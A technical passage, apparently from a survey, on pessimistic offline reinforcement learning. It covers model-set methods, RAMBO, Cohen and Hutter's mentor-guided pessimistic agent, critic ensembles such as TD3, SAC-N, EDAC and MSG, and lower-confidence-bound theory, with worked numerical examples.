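Uehara and Sun's method, constrained pessimistic policy optimisation, uses the data to select a set of models from a class of M candidates. In one version, the set contains every candidate whose average squared total variation distance from the maximum-likelihood model, measured on the recorded states and actions, is below a threshold. In the other, it contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is close enough to the highest. The second version is usually easier to compute, and Uehara and Sun prove the same guarantee for both.

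The main assumption is that one of the M candidates is the true dynamics. A likelihood-ratio argument, like the one behind the maximum-likelihood bound, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's log-likelihood is within ln(M/δ) of the highest, so the likelihood version of the set keeps it. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the set has to keep every model whose log-likelihood is within 16.8 of the best, including models under which the data are up to 20 million times less probable.

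The theorem holds for rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π,

real return of π − real return of π̂ ≤ c × √(C ln(c′M/δ) / n) / (1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of independent recorded transitions, and c and c′ are constants that Uehara and Sun do not specify. C measures coverage. For each candidate model, divide its average squared error on the states and actions that π visits by its average squared error on the data. C is the largest of these ratios.

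The bound depends only on how well the data cover π, so the data need not cover every policy. The agent ends up with a policy nearly as good as the best one the data cover, so the guarantee is modest if they cover only a mediocre policy. The policy π may also have memory, which helps when the data cover a good policy with memory but not the best memoryless policy.

The theorem does not use an admissible error estimator. A candidate model that fits the data can be arbitrarily wrong about an unseen action, and some candidate will usually predict disaster there, which makes planning against the worst candidate pessimistic about that action. If no candidate in the class predicts disaster, the assumptions behind the class have ruled it out.

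C is never larger than the greatest ratio of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often the data do, but it can be far smaller. Suppose that in every candidate model, a push moves the cart by an unknown constant times its force, plus Gaussian noise of a known size. A hard push uses three times the force of a gentle one, so an error in the constant causes three times as much error in the predicted movement. The total variation distance then grows at most threefold and its square at most ninefold, so C is at most 9 for a policy of hard pushes, even though the data contain only gentle ones. This bound depends on the assumption about force being right. If the wheels lock under a hard push, the true dynamics are outside the model class and the theorem no longer applies.

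To get a number out of the theorem, one can extend the likelihood argument from the maximum-likelihood model to the whole set. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the set contains the truth and every model in it has an average squared distance d² from the truth of at most 12 ln(M/δ)/n on the data. Combining this with the telescoping lemma gives a margin of

γ/(1 − γ)² × √(3C ln(M/δ) / n).

With a million candidate models, 95% confidence overall, C = 4 and γ = 0.9, about 1.7 million transitions reduce the margin to 1, out of a largest possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the same relative margin (10 out of 100) takes about 206 million. The bound still includes the square of the effective horizon, as the simpler bounds do. Using a set of models removes the need for a pointwise error estimate, but long horizons still require much more data.

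For infinite classes, Uehara and Sun replace M with a measure of how many functions are needed to bracket every model in the class. With finitely many states and no other structure, the number of transitions needed grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. They do not show how to find the worst model in a set of neural networks.

### Training the model to lower the policy's value

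Rigter and colleagues approximate the minimum by gradient descent. Their algorithm, RAMBO, first fits an ensemble of Gaussian networks to the data in the usual way. It then alternates between updating the policy to raise its return in the model and updating the model to lower that return. The model's loss is

λ × (return of the policy in the model) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions).

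The second term constrains the model only where there are data, so elsewhere the first term alone determines how the model changes. If the cart's data contain only gentle pushes and the policy starts to choose hard ones, these updates can shift the predicted result of a hard push towards the edge of the dock without lowering the likelihood of the data.

Updating the networks requires the gradient of the return with respect to their weights, which Rigter and colleagues derive in the same way as the standard policy gradient. For each imagined step, they compute r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a), the amount by which the outcome exceeded Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. The update makes outcomes that were better than expected less likely and those that were worse more likely. The algorithm does not use the ensemble's disagreement.

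The theorem requires a model inside a set with a fixed boundary, but Rigter and colleagues replace the boundary with a fixed weight λ and use the ordinary likelihood loss instead of the distance from the maximum-likelihood model. The model may therefore end up outside the set, or inside it but short of the worst point. Gradient descent may also stop at a model that is only locally the worst. If the policy's return in the learned model is higher than the minimum over the set, it need not be a lower bound on the true return.

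The experimental settings make the distance from the theorem clearer. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried three combinations of λ and the length of imagined runs. λ was 0.0003 in two of them and zero in the third. Setting λ to zero switches off the adversarial training, and on some datasets this worked best.

On the twelve D4RL datasets for simulated robots, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for MOReL, 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning and 34.5 for MOPO. Without the adversarial updates it averaged 57.9, so the updates helped overall. But Rigter and colleagues had picked the best of the three settings for each dataset by running the policies in the real environment. When they picked the setting from the offline value estimates alone, RAMBO averaged 65.5, about the same as MOReL.

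RAMBO did much worse on six maze tasks in which a four-legged robot receives a reward only at the goal. It averaged 11.2, while MOPO and MOReL scored zero and the model-free method Implicit Q-Learning scored 63.0. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based agents may be too aggressive and run into walls. If so, the adversarial training failed to make the model pessimistic enough to predict the collisions.

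### A handful of networks in place of the set

An agent can also skip the search and score a policy by the lowest return that any of a few separately trained networks predicts for it. This score is a lower bound on the policy's real return only if at least one network doesn't overestimate that return.

Suppose, generously, that each network is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a policy's return and that the errors are independent. Five networks all overestimate a given policy's return with probability 1/32, or about 3%. That might be acceptable for a single policy chosen in advance. But if the search compares 1,000 policies whose errors are also independent, about 31 will have a worst-case score above their true return, and the search favours those policies. To make it 95% likely that no score is too high, the ensemble would need 15 networks for 1,000 policies and 25 for a million.

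The numbers are not reassuring, because they assume an independence that does not hold. Adding more networks does not help when they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ordinary training also fits models to the data without searching for the worst model that fits, so their predictions away from the data are incidental. Uehara and Sun's set includes every candidate with an acceptable likelihood, however strange its predictions about unseen actions, and their guarantee depends on those strange candidates. RAMBO does search for them, but it can only find models that a Gaussian network can represent.

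### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter ask what worst-case planning could achieve with unlimited computing power. The environment may be random and may never return to an earlier state. It may also depend on everything that has happened so far, so it need not be a Markov decision process. They assume only that the true environment belongs to a countable class of world-models, each of which the agent gives positive prior probability, and that real rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, never fall below some positive minimum. The class can include every environment that a computer program can simulate. Values are multiplied by 1 − γ so that they also lie between 0 and 1.

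The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models. Suppose five models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first three, whose probabilities add up to 0.97, and with β = 0.98 it considers the first four. A larger β makes the set larger and the agent more pessimistic.

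Such an agent would never try anything new without help, so it has a mentor, which may be a human or an existing policy known to be safe. The agent also holds beliefs about how the mentor chooses actions. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and computes the value X of following that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if X is larger than its own worst-case value Y plus some positive random noise. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 2, X = 0.7 and Y = 0.5, the agent defers with probability 0.1. It also defers whenever Y is zero, which means that every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

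Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that following the mentor stays better by some fixed amount at infinitely many steps. At those steps the agent has at least some minimum probability of deferring, so from time to time it defers for k steps in a row and observes what happens when the mentor acts. Every world-model that stays near the top must then predict the next k steps under the mentor correctly. Because the pessimistic policy has the highest worst-case value, the mentor's advantage can't come from those k steps. It must come later, where discounting shrinks it by a factor of γᵏ. With γ = 0.9 and k = 50, at most about 0.005 is left. Since the argument works for every k, no fixed advantage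 can remain, and the agent eventually gains almost nothing by deferring.

The theorem compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, not from the beginning. An agent that had already wrecked the cart would easily match the mentor, because the mentor couldn't earn any reward with a wrecked cart either. Another theorem deals with preventing the wreck.

### The precedent theorem

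Let E be an event that has never happened, such as pushing a cart off a dock. Formally, E is a set of histories that end with an action. Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never makes E happen for the first time. This holds even if nobody defines E for the agent or knows about it.

The proof needs one additional world-model, the event model, which matches the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. The agent's class must contain this model. A class defined by limits on computing time and memory does, provided that a program can check for E using little enough of both.

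As long as E has not happened, the event model and the true model give the same probability to everything the agent observes. So if the event model started out c times as probable as the true model, it stays exactly c times as probable, however many years pass without an incident.

Now suppose the event model's current probability is greater than 1 − β. The models the agent leaves out have a total probability below 1 − β, so the event model can't be among them. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore doesn't cause E, because it follows a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one and defers to the mentor otherwise.

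It remains to show that the event model's probability stays high enough, which comes down to the truth's probability not falling too far. Bad luck can lower it for a while, because random observations sometimes favour a wrong model. But if w is the truth's current probability, the expected value of 1/w after the next observation is no higher than its present value. Doob's inequality, a standard result about such processes, then limits the chance that w ever falls to a fraction 1/k of its starting value to at most 1/k. So, if w₀ is the starting value,

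probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w₀).

Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.01 in the truth, and the event model is 0.001 times as probable as the truth. Then c × w₀ is 0.00001, and 99% assurance requires 1 − β = 0.0000001, or β = 0.9999999. With β = 0.99999 the bound is 1, which gives no assurance. With β = 0.9999999, the event model stays in the set as long as the truth's probability is above 0.0001. The chance that the truth's probability ever drops that far, to a hundredth of its starting value, is at most 1%.

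Cohen and Hutter point out that watching the mentor first can raise the starting belief in the truth. If it rises to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough. Watching does not change c, which depends on how complicated the event is to describe. If each additional bit of program length halves the prior probability, a c of 0.001 corresponds to an event that takes ten bits to specify. An event that takes 100 bits has a c of about 10⁻³⁰, and β would need more than thirty nines after the decimal point.

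The bound can fail only if the probability of the true model falls too low, and this condition is the same for every event. So if β gives 99% assurance for an event with c = 0.001, it gives the same 99% assurance for all events with c of at least 0.001 together, and the risks do not add up across those events.

### What the precedent theorem leaves open

The theorem limits the agent's actions, but in a random environment, whether an action leads to an accident can depend on chance. If E is "the cart has fallen", a gust can cause E between one action and the next. The event model still makes the agent avoid policies that often lead to E, but the theorem doesn't bound how often gusts cause it. Getting a bound requires defining E as taking an action with more than, say, a 1% risk of a fall. The theorem then applies only if a program in the agent's class can compute that risk.

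The mentor may also cause the event. Cohen and Hutter suggest that if the mentor would never do so, the event will probably never happen. Their own counterexample to a related idea shows that this suggestion needs care. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads pays 1 while tails pays ½. However close β is to 1, the agent's long-run share of heads ends up above one half. An observer who starts with even odds between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, the probability of this would be at most about 1%.

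The precedent theorem still holds in this example. If β is high enough, the agent will probably not make the choice that takes the observer past 99%. But it can choose heads often enough to bring the observer close to that threshold, and one of the mentor's ordinary tosses can then take the observer past it. A designer who relies on the mentor therefore has to trust the mentor in situations the agent has created, not just in those the mentor would have reached alone.

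Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that computing the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple classes of models. Their performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent needs or how often it asks before then. They also note that no general bound on lost reward is possible, since some environments contain traps from which no agent can recover.

Safety also conflicts somewhat with usefulness. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. In the example above, however, even a modest safety guarantee required 99.99999% pessimism. An agent that pessimistic can act only on patterns it has almost no doubt about, and a competent mentor has probably missed far fewer of those.

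Neural network ensembles contain no event models. Five equally weighted networks each have probability 0.2, so any β of 0.8 or more includes them all. But none of them matches the environment so far and then predicts ruin after an untried action, unless it happens to extrapolate that way. The theorem's c is therefore zero, and no choice of β gives any assurance.

### Later work by Cohen, Bengio and others

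Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda addressed the problem of resembling the mentor in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). Their agent imitates a demonstrator and ignores reward. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, they prove an upper limit on its probability under the imitator. The coin-flip example rules out this kind of guarantee for the pessimistic agent.

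A common practice is to penalise an agent for departing from a model that predicts a trusted policy. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that this is unreliable for a capable agent if the predictor is Bayesian. They propose using a cautious imitator as the reference instead.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also from 2024 and by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, applies pessimism to a separate safety check. Before the agent acts, the check searches for hypotheses that are plausible given the data and pessimistic about harm, and uses them to bound the probability of harm under the true but unknown hypothesis. It can then reject the action if the bound is too high. Unlike the precedent theorem, the check needs an explicit definition of harm, but it does not have to plan and can monitor an agent trained by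 any method. Turning the bounds into a practical safeguard remains an open problem.

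## How do ensembles of value functions make updates conservative?

An agent can also be pessimistic without a dynamics model, by training several estimates of value and relying on the low ones. Each estimate, often called a critic, is a function Q(s, a) that predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The agent has no true values to train on, so it moves Q(s, a) towards a target, r + γQ(s′, a′), which combines a recorded reward with its own estimate for the next state. An error in the estimate for one state therefore spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

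### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the cart can choose among eight pushes, each worth 3, and the agent's estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the eight averages 3.78 because picking the highest tends to pick an overestimate, as in model exploitation.

Q-learning, the standard algorithm for a small set of actions, uses the highest estimated value among the next state's actions in its target. If each maximum adds an overestimate of 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the overestimate builds up to 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ) = 9.9.

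Robots have continuous actions, so their algorithms usually train a policy to raise Q instead of comparing every action. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) that small policy updates of this kind still cause overestimation under mild conditions. They also measured this overestimation in a leading algorithm of the time by comparing the algorithm's average value estimate over 10,000 states with the returns of 1,000 runs. The estimates were clearly too high on the simulated hopper and walker.

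Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics towards one target,

r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

The minimum can be too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues argue that this does less harm. A policy seeks out overestimated actions and avoids underestimated ones, so underestimates spread less. The minimum also favours actions on which the critics agree. (For a cost, the cautious choice is the maximum.)

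Removing the minimum over two critics from TD3 reduced the average return from 3,305 to 1,837 on the hopper, from 4,565 to 2,579 on the walker and from 4,185 to 850 on the four-legged Ant. On half-cheetah the return rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, so taking the minimum does not improve the return on every task. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several experiments in which the minimum of two critics underestimated the true value.

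Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, treat the number of estimates N as a way to set the bias. Their target uses the action with the highest minimum over N estimates. If all M actions have the same true value and the errors are independent and uniform between −τ and τ, the expected bias in the target is

γτ(1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k from 1 to M.

With eight actions and τ = 1, the bias before discounting is 0.78 for one estimate, 0.40 for two, 0.13 for three, −0.06 for four and −0.44 for eight. The best N therefore depends on the number of actions and, in practice, on the errors, which the agent does not know.

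Underestimation can also hurt an agent that has to explore. Lan and colleagues built a small task in which one choice ends the run with no reward and the other leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When the noisy rewards were slightly positive on average, ordinary Q-learning found the right choice fastest, and an older method that always underestimates settled on the wrong one. When they were slightly negative, the underestimating method was fastest. An offline agent does not explore, so it suffers the full harm of overestimation without the benefit to exploration.

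### What the convergence theorems prove

Both minimum rules converge to the optimal values if the agent stores its estimates in a table. For the two-critic rule, Fujimoto and colleagues assume that:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1
- the agent samples every state-action pair infinitely often and keeps updating both tables
- rewards have finite variance
- the learning rates at each pair add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.

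The proof depends on the two tables sharing a target. Each update moves both tables the same fraction α of the way to that target, which multiplies the gap between them by 1 − α. As the gap shrinks to zero, taking the minimum stops having an effect, and the algorithm reduces to ordinary Q-learning.

So the estimates converge to the truth because the pessimism disappears. An offline agent can't rely on this result. It never updates the pairs missing from its data, so both tables keep their initial numbers there. At recorded pairs, the gap between the tables depends on the number of updates, not the amount of data. If the agent replays three recorded pushes a thousand times, the two tables will hold almost the same value, an average of three noisy outcomes.

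Lan and colleagues prove convergence for a family of algorithms that combine N tables into one target, under similar conditions on learning rates. The combination rule must return the highest action value when all the tables agree, and the combined value must not change by more than x if no estimate changes by more than x. Taking the minimum over tables and then the maximum over actions satisfies both requirements for any fixed N. The theorem also covers γ = 1 if every policy eventually reaches an end state and the tables start at zero there.

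Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, another common form of pessimism, fails the second requirement. With estimates of 3, 0 and 0, the result is 1 − 1.41 = −0.41. If the estimates change to 4, −1 and −1, each moves by only 1, but the result falls by 1.28 to −1.69. With γ = 0.9, an error can therefore grow by a factor of 1.15 in one update, so the usual proof of convergence no longer applies.

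### How much the minimum subtracts

If the N estimates of one value are independent draws from a Gaussian centred on the true value, their expected minimum is below the true value by a number of standard deviations that depends only on N. The last column gives this number when every pair of estimates instead has a correlation of 0.9.

| Number of estimates | Independent | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
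| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.9 means that the members share 90% of each estimate's error variance. Taking the minimum can't remove this shared error, because it shifts every estimate by the same amount. The minimum can only act on the error specific to each member, whose standard deviation is √0.1, or about 0.32, of the total. As a result, the minimum over 500 such members subtracts less than the minimum over four independent ones, which subtracts 1.03 standard deviations. The same arithmetic applies to ensembles of reward models.

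Taking the minimum of N independent estimates is roughly the same as subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean, and the multiple grows slowly as N increases. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) used this relationship to explain why a very simple offline method works.

### SAC-N and EDAC

SAC-N is Soft Actor-Critic with N critics instead of two. The target and the policy update both use the minimum of all N critics' estimates. SAC-N can train on a fixed dataset without estimating the behaviour policy or adding another penalty.

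On 18 D4RL datasets from three simulated robots, SAC-N averaged a score of 84.5, compared with 73.7 for Conservative Q-Learning and 16.2 for Soft Actor-Critic with two critics. An and colleagues also found that, as intended, taking the minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than those of recorded actions on half-cheetah data, and that the difference grew with N.

But N had to be large on some tasks, and An and colleagues tuned it. Ten critics were enough for half-cheetah and 20 for most walker datasets, but hopper used 200 to 500. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance.

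An and colleagues traced this to the slopes of the critics. Suppose three critics all assign a value of 3 to a recorded push of force 1. If their slopes are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 per unit of force, they assign 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 to a push of force 1.5. The minimum rises to 3.4, so the policy pushes harder although no data support it. If the slopes are −1, 0.5 and 1.5, the minimum falls to 2.5 and the policy stays at the recorded force. The minimum protects against an unfamiliar action only if at least one critic slopes downward in that direction, and a large ensemble is more likely to contain such a critic.

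Real actions have several dimensions, and the critics need to differ in all of them. An and colleagues show that if every pair of slopes has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, there is a direction in which the variance of the critics' values at distance k is at most k²ε divided by the number of action dimensions. (They assume unit-length slopes, exact agreement at the recorded action, and critics that are linear nearby.)

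Their second algorithm, EDAC, adds a term to the loss that penalises critics for having similar slopes at recorded actions. Its average score was 85.2, using 50 critics for the hopper and 10 for the other robots. On the hopper's "medium" data, 50 critics scored 7.3 without the extra term and 101.6 with it. SAC-N needed 500 critics to reach 100.3 on the same data. Under the Gaussian formula, going from 50 to 500 independent critics raises the penalty by only a third, so a moderate shortfall in pessimism can apparently ruin a policy.

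The weight of the extra term also affects performance. At five times the usual weight, the hopper's score on "medium-replay" data fell from 101.0 to 20.6. On data from a random policy, the usual weight reduced the score from 25.3 to 6.7, and An and colleagues turned the term off for that dataset.

Rewarding the critics for disagreeing about values did not work. On expert walker data, the best return across the three weights tried was 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC, because disagreement also rose at the recorded actions. EDAC keeps the critics' values close at the recorded actions and makes them diverge at nearby ones. This makes updates usefully cautious, but the amount of divergence depends on a training term and a tuned weight, so it is not a statistical estimate of how wrong the critics are.

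### Lower confidence bounds with a proof

A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a margin that covers the estimate's error with a stated probability. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses such bounds in pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm for runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

An example with a single decision shows why the margin is needed. Suppose one route has been recorded 10,000 times and gives a reward of 1 on 70% of trips and 0 on the rest. Ten other routes have been recorded once each and give a reward of 1 half the time. The chance that at least one of the ten gave a reward on its only recorded trip is 99.9%. An agent that picks the route with the highest recorded average will therefore almost certainly choose one of the ten and average 0.5 per trip instead of 0.7. Jin, Yang and Wang call this effect spurious correlation.

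Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.017 for the familiar route and 1.74 for each of the others, and with 95% confidence all eleven margins hold at once. Subtracting them leaves the familiar route with a score of about 0.68 and every other route with a score below zero.

For longer runs, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it uses the data to estimate the target r + V̂(s′) for every state-action pair, where V̂ is the pessimistic value already computed for the next step. It then subtracts a margin Γ(s, a) and picks the action with the highest result. The main condition is that, with high probability, Γ is at least as large as the error in the estimated target at every pair and step. This is close to the admissibility condition of Yu and colleagues, but it requires a bound only on the error in the average of one function, V̂, rather than on the distance between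 whole distributions.

Under that condition, the learned policy's return is lower than the optimal policy's by at most

2 × (expected sum of Γ along the optimal policy's runs).

The factor of two arises as in MOPO's theorem, because the margin and estimation error can each lower the optimal policy's score by Γ at every step. But Jin and colleagues sum Γ over runs in the real environment, and Yu and colleagues sum their error estimate over runs in the model.

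The bound contains no term for badly covered routes that the optimal policy never takes, so those routes can no longer mislead the agent. But if one of the ten barely recorded routes is the best, the bound is 2 × 1.74 = 3.48, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The theorem requires only that the data come from the environment in question, meaning that each recorded reward and next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The data need not cover any particular policy. Actions may have been chosen in any way that meets this condition, including by a policy that was learning as the data were collected. Records of doctors who acted on symptoms missing from the data would generally violate the condition.

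### Linear decision processes

The condition on Γ is only useful if someone can compute such a margin. Jin and colleagues do so for linear decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. If φ is the list of features at a pair, the margin is

β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded pairs.

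The square root measures how poorly the data cover the direction φ. Suppose a push has one feature, its force, and the data contain 99 pushes of force 1. With the small multiple set to 1, Λ = 100, and the square root is 0.1 for a push of force 1 and 0.3 for a push of force 3. A second feature that is zero throughout the data, such as locked wheels, would give 1. If every pair has its own feature, the square root is about 1/√n after n visits, so the formula extends visit counts to cases where data on one pair also reduce uncertainty about similar pairs.

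Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on their bound in the worst case by more than factors of d and H. Those factors can be large, because β is proportional to dH. With two features and runs of 20 steps, dH is 40. The margin for the well-recorded push would then be 4 per step, before constants and logarithms, even though the total reward can't exceed 20.

*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) later tightened this for finite states and actions. It uses a margin of order H/√n, which improves on applying the linear theory directly by a factor equal to the number of state-action pairs. With 20 steps and 10,000 visits to every pair on the optimal path at each step, the guarantee still allows a shortfall from the optimal return of 2 × 20 × 20/100 = 8 out of 20, again ignoring constants.

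*Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) replaces dH with √d by weighting the data according to their noise. In a simulated linear process, this version outperformed the original, and by more in longer runs. It outperformed the same algorithm without pessimism only when the dataset was large, which suggests a provable margin can be too cautious to help when there is little data.

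### When disagreement equals the required penalty

An ensemble can approximate the square root without computing Λ. Bai and colleagues make this connection through Bayesian linear regression in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their algorithm, PBRL, penalises the disagreement of bootstrapped critics. Suppose Q is linear in the features, the training targets have Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the weights have a Gaussian prior whose precision is the small multiple in Λ. Given the data, the weights have covariance Λ⁻¹, so the standard deviation of Q at a state-action pair is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). If the ensemble members are independent draws from that distribution, their disagreement approaches this value as the ensemble grows.

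The result gives the form of the penalty, but practitioners still have to choose β, which sets its size. The proof requires a β far larger than any that is useful in practice. With ten ensemble members, the measured standard deviation is also off by about 24% on average.

The members also have to train on resampled data or on targets with added noise to act as draws from the right distribution. If linear members differ only in their starting weights and train to convergence on the same three noisy pushes, they all reach the same least-squares fit. They then agree completely about such pushes, even though three pushes are very little data, and disagree only in directions that the data miss altogether. The critics of SAC-N train on the same batches towards the same targets, so their disagreement is closer to that of members that differ only in their starting weights. It can show that an action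 is missing from the data, but it is a poor measure of how precisely three noisy examples determine a value.

PBRL also trains on actions outside the data. With neural networks, the features change during training, so the calculation above no longer applies exactly.

### How a shared target can reverse the penalty

TD3, SAC-N and EDAC train every critic towards the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that this can make the final estimates optimistic.

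Subtracting the critics' standard deviation from a shared target can raise the predicted value of an action that is missing from the data. Suppose the critics are linear in force, and the data contain one push of force 1 and one of force 2. The line through their target values y₁ and y₂ predicts 2y₂ − y₁ for a push of force 3. Suppose also that the critics' values for the state after the first push have a standard deviation of 1, while their values for the state after the second push are the same. With γ = 0.9, subtracting one standard deviation lowers y₁ by 0.9, which raises the predicted value of the unseen push by 0.9. The critics all fit the same line because they share targets, so their standard deviation at the unseen push is zero and subtracting it doesn't cancel the increase.

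If each critic instead uses its own estimate of the next state's value, y₁ has a standard deviation of 0.9 across the ensemble. The predictions for the unseen push have the same standard deviation, so subtracting it at the end lowers the estimate by 0.9.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum proved the general version for infinitely wide neural networks that differ only in their starting weights, assuming a fixed deterministic policy and runs that never end. With independent targets, the method carries each member's errors back through the sequence of updates before computing their standard deviation, which can't be negative. With a shared target, it computes standard deviations first and then carries them back, which can make some of them negative, as in the example with the line.

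They also tested how often this happens, using linear critics on random datasets of five runs with five steps each. They started 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the updates would diverge. In 221 simulations, at least one pair received a bonus instead of a penalty.

Independent targets guarantee only that the final estimate is below the ensemble's average. If all the critics overestimate a value by the same amount, the final estimate can still be too high.

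The remedy is an algorithm called MSG, in which each critic trains on its own target and the policy maximises the mean of the critics' estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation. It did best on the six maze tasks on which most model-based methods had failed. MSG averaged 83.6 there with 64 critics and 74.4 with four, compared with 63.0 for Implicit Q-Learning. The versions with shared targets, which differ from MSG by two lines of code, failed on the mazes with both ensemble sizes.

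The evidence from the standard robots is more mixed. With four critics, a shared minimum did as well as MSG, but a shared mean minus standard deviation did worse than a single critic. Increasing the number of critics to 64 made the shared minimum significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets. However, An and colleagues obtained excellent scores on the same robots with a shared minimum over as many as 500 critics. Their results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the mean minus the standard deviation and shows only that a bonus can occur. The two groups also tuned different algorithms.

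Judging by MSG's settings, disagreement alone seems to understate the critics' error. Ghasemipour and colleagues subtracted four or eight standard deviations on the mazes. If the critics' errors had a correlation of 0.9, eight standard deviations of disagreement would equal about 2.5 standard deviations of the actual error. On most of these tasks they also added a term from Conservative Q-Learning that lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. They found that this term can be necessary when the data are narrow, such as recordings of an expert only, or when small deviations have large consequences, as on the hopper.

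The critics also had to be separate networks. Designs that save compute by sharing most of the weights between critics were competitive on the standard robots but failed on the mazes in most settings. Training 64 separate critics took about nine times as long as training one.

### From model uncertainty to value uncertainty

Ensembles of dynamics models can also produce uncertainty about value. When the models predict different next states, the value of the next state is uncertain, and so is the value of every earlier decision that might lead there.

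The uncertainty Bellman equation, which O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues proposed in 2017 for exploration, describes how. If w(s, a) is the variance in value that comes from not knowing the outcome of one step, the total variance U satisfies

U(s, a) = w(s, a) + γ² × (average of U at the next state and action).

The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². If w = 0.01 at every step and γ = 0.9, then U = 0.01/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.053, and the standard deviation is about 0.23. Subtracting the one-step standard deviation of 0.1 from every reward gives a total discounted penalty of 1, more than four times that standard deviation of 0.23.

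The smaller figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. This is reasonable if no state occurs twice in a run and the agent learns about each state separately. If a network repeats the same error at every push, as happens with the particles that kept their ensemble member, the errors add up to 1 after all.

POMBU, an online algorithm by Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), applies this idea to an ensemble of dynamics models. It derives an upper bound on the uncertainty of Q from the models and uses it to make policy updates more conservative, and so more likely to improve the real return. The algorithm aims for improvement with high probability, but that probability is only as reliable as the ensemble's estimate of model error.

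Fang and colleagues also penalise disagreement about value, but they average Q over several next states from each model before comparing the models, which removes some of the environment's own randomness. For the fair coin flip between +1 and −1, a penalty based on single draws would be about 1 even if every model were exact. Averaging ten draws per model would reduce it to about 0.32. The penalty is subtracted at every step, so it adds up in the more cautious way.

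CBOP, an offline algorithm by Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), combines an ensemble of critics with an ensemble of dynamics models. It can estimate a value from the critics alone, or simulate several steps with the dynamics models and use the critics only for the final state. Longer simulations rely more on the models and less on the critics. CBOP weights the estimates from different simulation lengths by the inverse of their variance, then takes a lower bound on the result.

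Suppose the critics alone give 10 with a variance of 4, and a five-step run gives 12 with a variance of 1. The weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the combined estimate is 11.6, and its standard deviation is 0.89 if the two errors are independent. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 10.7. But both estimates use the same critics, so their errors are probably correlated. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and the lower bound would be 10.4.

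## When is an update guaranteed not to make the policy worse?

An agent that picks the policy with the highest lower bound can still replace its current policy with a worse one, because the bound may badly underestimate the current policy. Safe policy improvement requires comparing the new policy directly with the current one, the baseline, and showing that with high probability the new policy is at most a stated margin worse. The oldest guarantees of this kind assume that the agent can measure the effect of a change in the real environment.

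### Mixing in a new policy

The advantage of an action is the change in return if the agent takes that action once and then goes back to its old policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that

new return − old return = (average advantage over the states and actions that the new policy visits) / (1 − γ).
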